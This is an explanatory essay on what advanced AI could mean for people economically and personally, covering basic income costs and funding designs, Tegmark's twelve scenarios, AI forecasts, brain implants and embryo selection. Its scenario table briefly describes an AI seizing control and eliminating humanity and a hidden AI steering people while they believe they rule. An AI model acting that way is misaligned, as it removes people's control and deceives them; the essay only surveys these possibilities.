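# What advanced AI could mean for people in the long run: basic income, enhancement, being left behind, or being kept as pets

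## The four outcomes and what they assume

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do nearly all useful work better and more cheaply than people can. Most of the futures that writers have imagined for people living through such a change are versions of four outcomes. People may live on a share of what the machines produce. They may alter their bodies and minds to keep up with AI. They may be left behind or replaced by artificial successors. Or they may live as dependents of minds more capable than their own, much like well-kept pets. Whether AI might instead kill everyone is a separate subject with its own large literature.

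### Abundance and redundancy

All four outcomes assume abundance and redundancy. Abundance means that output grows large enough for everyone alive to live well on it. Redundancy means that producing this output no longer takes human work. Redundancy holds under full automation, when machines can do every economically useful task at least as well as people and at lower cost. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, would then probably shrink, and more income would go to owners of capital and land. Economists disagree about whether wages would collapse.

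The four outcomes assume a world where both premises hold. There is plenty for everyone, but people can no longer get a share of it through wages. Their income has to come from ownership, a government payment or the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

AI can also create abundance without making human workers redundant. Suppose machines take over nine tenths of the steps in building a house or treating a patient, and people must still do the last tenth. Output rises a great deal, but nothing gets finished without those people, so they may earn high pay. Many adults would go on earning a living. The need for human work also limits how far output can grow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), who point out that sectors with little AI may hold down the gains of the whole economy.

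Redundancy without abundance is the worst combination for ordinary people. If a machine does a job for 95% of the worker's wage, the employer saves 5% of that wage and the worker loses all of it. If this happened in every occupation at once, and the displaced workers found no other work, total output would hardly rise, and any payment to support them would have to come out of incomes not much larger than today's. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) describes a mild form of this. He estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and he thinks it plausible that the labour share will fall at the same time.

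If neither premise holds, the economy goes on much as it does now, with some people losing jobs and others finding new ones. The Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting project at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI will raise GDP by just 1.5% by 2035. In that case, retraining is a more natural remedy than a new way of distributing income.

Although the premises are logically separate, the strongest argument for abundance also assumes redundancy. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, more machines produce more ideas, which lead to better machines, and growth accelerates because the supply of human workers no longer limits it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) estimate roughly even odds of such "explosive" growth by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

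Most experts expect far less change. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Even then, the experts forecast economic growth of around 4% a year by 2050, with 55% of American adults in the labour force, down from 62%. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. At 4% a year, output doubles in about 18 years, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. On this forecast, redundancy would not hold by mid-century, and abundance would hold only partly at best. However, the economists were much less sure of their forecasts for this scenario than of their ordinary ones, and their answers varied more.

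### Three questions that separate the outcomes

If both premises hold, the four outcomes differ in who owns the output, who makes the major decisions, and whether humans themselves change.

| Outcome | Who owns the output? | Who makes the large decisions? | Do humans change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | People at large, through taxes or ownership stakes | Humans | No |
| Enhanced | Altered humans, alongside machines | Altered humans, perhaps with machines | Yes |
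| Left behind or replaced | A few people, or machines | The same few people, or machines | No, but successors may take their place |
| Kept | Machines | Machines | Not necessarily |

The best-known form of support is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person, regardless of income, wealth or whether they work. Enhancement means changing human bodies or minds with drugs, genetic changes, implants or software so that they exceed the normal human range. The extreme case is an upload, a hypothetical working copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer.

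Superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task, matters to the question of who decides. Full automation depends on cost as well as ability, and a society could in principle reach it with many specialised machines, none of them fit to govern. A basic income requires only that level of automation, while being kept as pets also requires a machine that can run a society, even if humans object.

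Supported and kept people might live the same way from day to day, with the same houses and income, but only supported people could change the arrangement if they came to dislike it. Kept people, like those left behind, are disempowered, meaning that they survive, perhaps in comfort, without real influence over the direction of their civilisation. They differ from those left behind in having someone who provides for them.

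These outcomes can coexist, and one can turn into another. Suppose a parliament taxes the owners of machines to pay everyone a basic income, and over the years leaves more and more of the budget, the courts and national defence to an AI with better judgement than its members. The payments continue, but at some point the citizens go from being supported to being kept as pets, and perhaps nobody could say when. Enhancement can also lead to some people being left behind, by other humans rather than by machines. If it is expensive or risky, some people will go without, and those who are enhanced may end up with most of the earnings and make most of the decisions.

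Some of these changes are easier to reverse than others. A legislature can raise a basic income that proves too low, but replacement is a clear case of lock-in, a choice or situation that later generations cannot undo.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known catalogue of such futures is *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them in a short guide for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers which they preferred.

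| Scenario | What happens | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without private property, on a guaranteed income | Supported |
| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the wealth and technology it produces | Supported, if its controllers share |
| Libertarian Utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | Enhanced |
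| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who look on them as worthy heirs | Replaced |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Kept |
| Protector God | A hidden AI looks after human happiness while people feel in charge | Kept |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | Kept |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to prevent a rival one | Outside |
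| Conquerors | An AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | Outside |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | Outside |
| Reversion | People go back to a pre-technological life | Outside |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means first | Outside |

Several of these placements are debatable. Libertarian Utopia contains unaltered humans as well as cyborgs and uploads, and Tegmark says those who own land can lease a little of it to the machines and live on the rent for as long as their property rights last. Egalitarian Utopia also has cyborgs and uploads, but it depends on the guaranteed income. It may not contain superintelligence. The consultancy Innovation Vista, in a summary of the book, counts it among the futures in which nobody builds one because there is no incentive to.

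Gatekeeper is the hardest to place. Its superintelligence makes one very large, permanent decision for humanity and leaves people to run everything else. It falls just outside the kept outcome because the superintelligence does not provide for people, and because the helper robots are slightly less intelligent than humans, so people may not be completely redundant.

Enslaved God is the only one of Tegmark's scenarios in which a superintelligence exists and humans alone direct events, and it depends on keeping that superintelligence confined. He has no separate scenario for a world in which a few people own the machines and everyone else survives with little, although that is the obvious future to fear for anyone worried about the concentration of wealth. The closest is Enslaved God with selfish controllers.

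### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems in late 2026 do much office work passably, but they fall well short of full automation. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a person would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are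 Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' own work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

Forecasters looking at this record disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the early end. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that an AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May, gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that "artificial general intelligence" exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, while superforecasters, people with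 a proven record of accurate prediction, expect it in 2047.

Differences in definition do not explain this gap, because Lifland and colleagues expect the harder milestone sooner. Their milestone is an AI better than top experts at virtually everything, while the panel's is an AI that beats 90% of professionals on at least nine tenths of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Part of the gap comes from Lifland and colleagues' assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, and part from timing, since the panel answered months before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Neither group is predicting when all work will be automated, since both milestones leave out manual work. The panel's also allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker, and few employers would switch at that price.

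Researchers who give a date for full automation give very different ones depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks some of them when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could be built to do so in every occupation. Any machine that met the first description would also meet the second, so the dates should be close. In the latest survey, taken in December 2024, respondents gave even odds of the first by 2042 and the second by 2098, as Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but the occupation question is only about when machines could be built. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

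Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. However, the forecasts of fast progress have themselves shifted within months. In August the AI Futures Project judged that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. By November its forecasters had concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of that scenario. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

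Much of the dispute is about whether AI that does AI research will sharply accelerate its own improvement. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would happen in two within the next few years, while superforecasters gave 8%. Agreement on this point would still leave much of the economic question open. Karger and colleagues found that experts differ about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about when such AI will arrive. A forecaster can therefore expect it within a few years and still doubt that either abundance or redundancy will follow soon after.

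## Supported by a share of the output: basic income and shared ownership

Supporters of a universal basic income think full automation could free people from having to work without leaving anyone poor, because machines would do the work and rising output would make it cheap for a society to give everyone an income.

### The case for separating income from work

The economist John Maynard Keynes described such a future in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected people in advanced countries to be four to eight times better off within a century, and to need only about fifteen hours of work a week. He thought their real difficulty would be learning to live well with so much free time. American incomes have risen about as much as he predicted, but working hours have fallen far less. Keynes said little about who would own the machines, which matters much more to people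 with no wages than to people who still earn wages for fifteen hours a week.

Many supporters argue that a basic income would make people freer. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs held that people are only really free to do something if they have the means as well as the right. With a basic income, someone can turn down a degrading job, leave a partner they depend on for money, or spend years on music that nobody will pay for. They don't lose the payment by earning more, and no official has to judge whether they deserve it. In the seminar transcript *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (GovAI, 2022), Altman, who heads OpenAI, said he did not trust "paternalistic institutions" to decide what people need.

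The usual moral objection to a basic income is that it makes people who work support others who could work but would rather not. This objection is much weaker under full automation, because nobody has to work longer to pay for someone else's leisure. The owners of the machines would still pay, but out of their returns. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the investor Vinod Khosla, who thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, asked why an economy of extreme abundance should still aim at efficiency. If he is right, the standard worry that high taxes shrink the economy would matter much less than it does now.

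### What it would cost

The United States has roughly 270 million adults and a GDP of about $31 trillion. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, or about 10.5% of GDP. The table shows the cost after 20 years of growth if the payment rises only with inflation. The last column shows what each adult would get if the country kept spending 10.5% of GDP on the payments.

| Growth per year | GDP after 20 years, in today's prices | Cost of $12,000 per adult | Payment at 10.5% of GDP |
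|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $46 trillion | 7.0% of GDP | $17,800 |
| 5% | $82 trillion | 3.9% of GDP | $31,800 |
| 10% | $209 trillion | 1.6% of GDP | $80,700 |

These figures hold the number of adults constant. Karger and colleagues' experts forecast growth of around 4% in a world with highly capable AI. At that rate, the cost would be just under 5% of GDP. A payment of $12,000 would then be affordable, but it is less than the official poverty line for an American living alone, which is about $16,000.

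American taxes come to about 25% of GDP, according to *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), so paying for a basic income on top of existing spending today would raise that to around 35%, close to the average for rich countries. Consumption makes up about two thirds of the economy, so a tax of about 16% on everything people buy would cover the payment if they kept buying as much as before. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay about $6,300 of this tax and be $5,700 better off after the basic income. Only people who spend more than about $76,000 a year would lose money. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, told the GovAI seminar that combining a basic income with a consumption tax can favour the poor more than the income tax does.

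Elon Musk, who calls his more generous version "universal high income", thinks the government could simply send people the money. According to Financial Express' *Trump open to 'Sovereign Wealth' fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance* (2026), he wrote in June 2026 that this would cause no inflation as long as the output of goods and services grew faster than the money supply. That condition would be hard to meet, because creating $3.2 trillion would add about 14% to the American money supply in the first year. Output would have to grow by about as much, unless people spent their money more slowly.

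Fortune (2026) reports that Altman has warned GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". If prices fall faster than output grows, GDP in dollars shrinks even as people get more goods. A payment fixed in dollars would then buy more each year while taking a larger share of GDP, so the table uses constant prices.

### What a government could tax

Governments rely heavily on wage taxes, so the automation that makes a basic income affordable could also remove the money to pay for it. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed taxing companies and land instead. The title refers to the rule that computer chips double in power for the same price about every two years. Altman imagined housing, education and food getting cheaper at the same rate.

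Under Altman's plan, every company above a certain size would hand over 2.5% of its market value each year in new shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18. Altman put the value of American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade and then lose 15% because of the tax, leaving $136 trillion. Dividing 2.5% of that among 250 million adults would give each about $13,500 a year.

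Altman wanted the tax paid in shares because companies can disguise their profits, delay them or move them abroad. Paying in shares also transfers ownership to citizens. If they kept all their shares, they would own about 39% of each taxed company after 20 years.

He would phase in the tax, with the full rate applying only after GDP had grown by 50%. That would take about four years at 10% annual growth, eight at 5% and twenty at 2%. If AI displaced many workers without much growth, those workers could wait two decades for the full payment.

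Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but expected people to avoid the tax by moving their wealth into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that taxing companies is easier than taxing people, because a company has a share price. Taxing private companies this way works less well, and Altman would let the largest postpone the tax for a limited number of years or pay it in cash.

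Korinek and Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, distinguish between the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum needed to persuade someone to make it, and rent, which is anything above that. A government can tax rent heavily without discouraging investment, but a tax on the normal return reduces investment. By this test, Altman's land tax does little harm, because the amount of land stays the same. His company tax is riskier, because an annual tax of 2.5% of a company's value would take half the return on an investment that earns 5% a year.

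Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as long as people do most of the consuming. A permanent 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth. Owners of machines pay it when they spend their returns, and they are not penalised for saving.

They also consider a later stage in which machines own the capital and either reinvest the output or spend it on their own goals. A consumption tax then doesn't reach most of the economy, so the government has to take a share of the machines' capital each year. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how impatient people are. If people value next year's consumption at 96% of this year's, the rate is 4%, regardless of the machines' productivity or goals.

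The best tax rate rises to about 11% if capital grows by 20% a year before tax and we make a different assumption about how willing people are to wait for higher consumption. On $100 of capital, that rate would give people about $13 in the first year, compared with $5 at the lower rate. But the lower rate leaves more capital to grow, so after about 14 years it gives people more each year. This assumes that people can still collect taxes from the machines.

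Other proposals target AI specifically. *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence* reports that OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper includes a "robot tax" on companies that cut costs by replacing workers with automated systems. Gale rejected an earlier robot tax suggested by Bill Gates, arguing that if a robot is any labour-saving device, a washing machine is one too. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when households buy them, for example with a charge per token, the small unit of text that language models process. They would mostly save taxes on robots and computing hardware for the later stage, because taxing these earlier would discourage useful investment.

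### Four ways of giving people a share

A government can give people cash, shares of their own, a dividend from shares that it holds for them, or time on the machines.

In the simplest design, the government collects a tax and sends everyone the same amount of cash each month. People don't need to know how to invest and can't lose the money on a bad stock, but they don't come to own anything new.

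Universal basic capital gives every person an account of shares in productive assets, and they live on the dividends rather than on a benefit. This would be a large change, because the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The weakness of this design is that people can sell their shares. Someone who sells everything at 25 to pay off a debt may later have neither shares nor a job. The law could forbid selling, but the shares would then be more like a pension than ordinary property. Altman's plan combines universal basic capital with cash.

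In a sovereign fund, the state holds the shares and pays out the returns. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" of this kind, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Gardels notes that the company did not specify how the fund would be financed. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In the title of his article, *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio calls the paper an advertisement.

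American politicians soon proposed their own versions. President Trump spoke of making the public "partners in this revolution", as Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reports, and people in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Companies would donate these shares, but the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold them, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would instead require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their stock. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values that stake at $7 trillion. Financial Express reports that it could pay each citizen about $1,000 a year.

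If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, a donated stake of 1% to 5% is worth between $140 billion and $700 billion. At a 5% return, that stake would pay each adult between $26 and $130 a year. Even Sanders's fund is far too small to support people without wages. Paying every adult $12,000 a year from a 5% return would take a fund of about $65 trillion, more than Altman's 2021 figure for all American companies combined.

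Unlike a donation, a compulsory transfer can also discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood argue that an unexpected one-off levy does less damage than a yearly tax on normal returns, because the owners have already invested. But they consider such a levy impractical, since investors would fear that the government might impose another.

The last design gives people a claim on computing power. Altman, who had earlier backed a trial of cash payments to more than 3,000 people, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning time on a future AI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. In an interview on 30 April 2026, he said he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's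 *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now favours shared ownership of computing power, company shares or something similar.

The value of a slice would depend on how it was defined. A fixed number of hours on a particular chip would lose value as better chips arrived, while a fixed fraction of all capacity would grow with the industry. Somebody would have to keep replacing worn-out hardware to maintain that capacity. People with no use for computing time would depend on finding a buyer for it to get money for food and other needs.

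| Design | Who can cut it off | What happens if asset prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from taxes | The legislature, in any budget | Payments can continue if the tax is on consumption or the state borrows; a tax on company value brings in less |
| Universal basic capital | A government willing to seize or heavily tax private property; companies can also stop paying dividends | Each owner bears the loss, and those who have to sell cannot recover it |
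| Sovereign fund | The government, by changing the payout or spending the fund | Everyone shares the loss, and the fund can spread it over several years |
| Claim on computing power | The company that runs the data centres, or a government with power over it | People can still use their time, but may get less for selling it |

Korinek and Lockwood see shared ownership as insurance, because the shares pay well if AI transforms the economy and wages shrink. If AI progress stalls, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers without making much profit for its makers, which could happen if competition drives down the price of AI services. A fund that also owns the firms using AI, as OpenAI suggests, is better protected against this. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want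 the government as a shareholder as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty becoming profitable.

Ownership also changes what voters want. Altman sees it as an advantage that everyone with shares in a company wants the share price to rise. But the same interest would give the public, and a government that owned half the industry, a reason to oppose safety rules that lowered profits. Cash payments funded by a general consumption tax create less of this conflict.

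### Land and other things that machines cannot multiply

Automation makes goods cheap when machines can produce more of them, but the supply of land is fixed, and so is the number of homes with a view of a particular bay. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earths and some unique datasets. Status is also scarce, since only a few people can be at the top of any ranking. Keynes thought the desire to feel superior to others might have no limit, and Altman has said much the same about the desire for status.

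A basic income could therefore buy more of most things and still not cover the rent. Suppose someone spends $6,000 a year on manufactured goods and $6,000 on renting the land under their home. If the goods become 90% cheaper and the rent triples, their yearly costs rise from $12,000 to $18,600. Altman's example of a house that costs little more than hiring the robots to build it assumes "land you already own".

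A land tax partly solves this problem because its revenue rises with land values. But a 2.5% tax would have paid each adult only about $3,000 a year, based on Altman's 2021 figures.

People who own land could also live directly on rising rents, without a basic income. In Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia, the machines need sites for factories, power plants and data centres but can't make more land, so they bid up rents as their economy grows. A family that owns ten acres might lease one of them and live well on the income, because nearly everything it buys has become cheap. The family needs secure ownership of its land, but no useful skills or welfare payments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of this view, common among people who expect AI to replace workers but not to overturn civilisation, in which people remain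 in the economy as owners and consumers even if machines do nearly all the work.

The argument works best for people who already own land, and many do not. Rising rents enrich owners but raise the cost of living for tenants, who must bid against machines for housing. Owners who sell early lose the later gains. Rents might also stop rising if the machines can build in deserts, at sea or in space, where they would not have to lease from anyone. Taxing land rent and sharing the revenue among all citizens would help tenants, but it would bring back the government payment that this version was supposed to make unnecessary. With or without such a tax, someone has to enforce property rights against machine tenants far more capable than their human landlords.

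### People outside the paying country

Every American plan described here pays only Americans. If AI companies earn money worldwide but pay dividends only at home, a clerk in Manila could lose her job to an American model and get nothing from the fund.

A worldwide basic income would be much harder to afford. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the world's approximately 5.8 billion adults would cost about $70 trillion a year, close to 60% of world output. The same payment would still cost more than a fifth of world output after 20 years of 5% growth, or about 9% after 20 years of 10% growth. A payment of $1,000 a year would cost about 5% of world output today, and it would mean far more to someone in a poor country than to most Americans.

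Other countries have some options that don't depend on American generosity. They can tax AI services through the sales taxes that many already have, and their governments can buy shares in foreign AI companies. But neither option helps much where people have little to spend and the state has little to invest. AI companies could also sign a windfall clause, a promise to share exceptionally large profits widely. It could cover people in every country, though Korinek and Lockwood describe these clauses as voluntary.

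### Bryson's objection

Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, objects to basic income on behalf of the people who would receive it. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) suggests that transhumanists, who want technology to change human nature, and people who want faster technological progress often favour basic income because they think most people have nothing worthwhile to contribute, so giving them money seems humane. She adds that if paying for everyone ever became too expensive, whoever was in charge could "just cut off the spigot".

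Bryson also thinks that work gives people security that money does not. People with a skill that others need are safer because others depend on them, and employers are safer because their workers depend on them. People outside the economy lose this protection and become expendable, at least to a tyrant. She would rather raise the minimum wage and improve working conditions, so that more people have money to hire one another.

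Her account of motives does not fit every supporter. Sanders argues that AI was built on publicly funded research and humanity's accumulated knowledge, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. By that argument, a dividend pays people for something that was already partly theirs. Van Parijs's case for freedom also does not assume that people are useless.

Her remedy suits an economy that still needs workers. Under full automation, a minimum wage protects nobody, because employers have no reason to hire people at any legal wage when machines are cheaper, and raising the minimum would only make machines more attractive. Her point about security still holds, however. Giving people shares in their own names makes the money harder to cut off than a monthly payment, but it doesn't make anyone depend on the people who hold the shares, and a government that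 no longer needs its citizens' work may find it easier to take their shares too.

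## Changing ourselves to keep pace: human enhancement

A dividend can replace a wage, but it doesn't make people needed. Supporters of human enhancement propose changing people instead, so that they become more capable as machines improve. They argue that enhancement would make human lives better whatever happens in AI, and that people need it to stay relevant beside AI. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

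### Enhancement as a good in itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote one of the best-known defences of the first claim, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He defines a posthuman as a being whose capacity to stay healthy, think or enjoy life is far beyond what any human can reach today without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way.

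His argument starts from what people already want. They buy cars with air bags, see doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work. In one survey he cites, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking. He suspects that many people don't want to live that long because they imagine spending the extra years in poor health. He also describes how enhancement might feel, starting with a bad knee that heals and difficult books that become easier. By 170, the same person enjoys music and games that no present human could follow.

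Bostrom deliberately leaves out feasibility, cost, side effects and social consequences, so he concludes only that enhancement would be worth having if those problems could be solved. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), arguing that parents who can choose among possible children have a moral reason to choose the one likely to have the best life.

Neither argument depends on competition with machines. Fifty more healthy years would be good for someone even if a machine could do everything better.

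### The argument from keeping pace

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks people will keep up with AI by merging with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers in the cloud. Elon Musk has similar hopes for Neuralink, the brain implant company he co-founded. According to TechYes' *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?*, he promised superhuman abilities and minds merged with AI.

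Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people need augmentation to keep control of AI. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of having an AI agent do a task, but checking the result still takes human time. In their model, the cost of checking a task is:

(checker's wage × time until the outcome is known) ÷ (checker's experience × value of past records)

The last term grows as a firm collects records of earlier checks and failures. As the gap between doing and checking widens, firms have a reason to use unchecked work, because they keep the savings while society bears much of the risk. The supply of good checkers also shrinks as the junior jobs that once trained experts disappear and experts turn their own knowledge into training data for their replacements. AI could check other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. They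 call augmentation "the only viable path to maintaining sovereignty over the agentic economy".

Many of their recommendations require no surgery, such as better interfaces for inspecting AI's work and simulated practice for people who can no longer learn on the job, much as pilots train in flight simulators. Their formula suggests that a sharper mind would have limited benefits. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, no implant will make them appear sooner. They concede that the future may rely on AI to verify AI, with human institutions keeping the verifiers aligned. In that case, improving those institutions might matter more than enhancing people's brains.

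### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface turns the electrical activity of nerve cells into commands for a machine. Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user tries to move a hand, software interprets the signals and moves a cursor on a screen.

Brain implants can already help paralysed people communicate. A man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used an implant from the University of California, Davis, to speak with 99% accuracy over two years of daily use (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). In another study, a paralysed participant typed 22 words a minute, while able-bodied people of the same age text at about 27 (Smithsonian Magazine, *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*).

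In November 2026, American regulators allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application for approval. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have used the company's implant and that it remains experimental. The human trials listed on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are all for people with paralysis, severe speech problems or poor vision. According to Contrary Research, the company plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe.

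Neuralink is well behind its early plans. A 2023 investor plan projected that 117 people would receive implants by the end of 2026, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, the head of a competing company says "high-volume" production realistically means hundreds of implants a year, rising to low thousands and eventually perhaps tens of thousands. Even at 50,000 implants a year, reaching 1% of American adults would take 54 years.

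Engineers measure the speed of a brain implant in bits per second. Ten bits per second is like picking one of about a thousand equally likely targets every second. Three people in a 2017 Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first patient had reached 9.51 by mid-2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32.

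Neuralink says this beats most able-bodied people, but nobody has independently checked the comparison, according to an October 2026 report by ETV Bharat. The company's figure for an able-bodied person using a mouse is 8 to 10 bits per second (Tesla Mag, *Neuralink*, 2026). In *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, Łysoń (2026) is more interested in whether an implant can work every day without constant correction. Neuralink says some users now spend ten minutes a week recalibrating theirs instead of ten minutes a day.

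Neuralink's record has therefore risen by 19% in a little over two years. Over a similar period, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling in less than a year, as Catalini and colleagues note. Musk expects implants to become orders of magnitude faster. The rival company Paradromics has achieved more than 200 bits per second, but in a preclinical benchmark, not with human users (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026, *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*).

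### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

The gain depends on how much the scores differ between embryos. Siblings vary about half as much as unrelated people do, measured by variance. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a score explains a share *R²* of the variance in IQ, the predicted IQs of sibling embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*R²*/2). The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives:

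expected gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(*R²*/2)

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points between embryos, which implies a genetic score that explains half the variance. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

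Later estimates are lower. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used genetic data from 2016 and 2017 to argue that common variants could explain about a third of the variance, which limits the gain to 9 points. Real scores explain less. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated the average gain with the technology of the time at about 2.5 points. In large families, they also found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest. In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising a gain of more than six points from ten embryos. By the formula, that would require a score explaining about 14% of the variance.

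All of these figures are predictions, and nobody selected this way has grown up yet. They also assume that the parents have ten healthy embryos and that the best one leads to a birth, which is optimistic for many couples.

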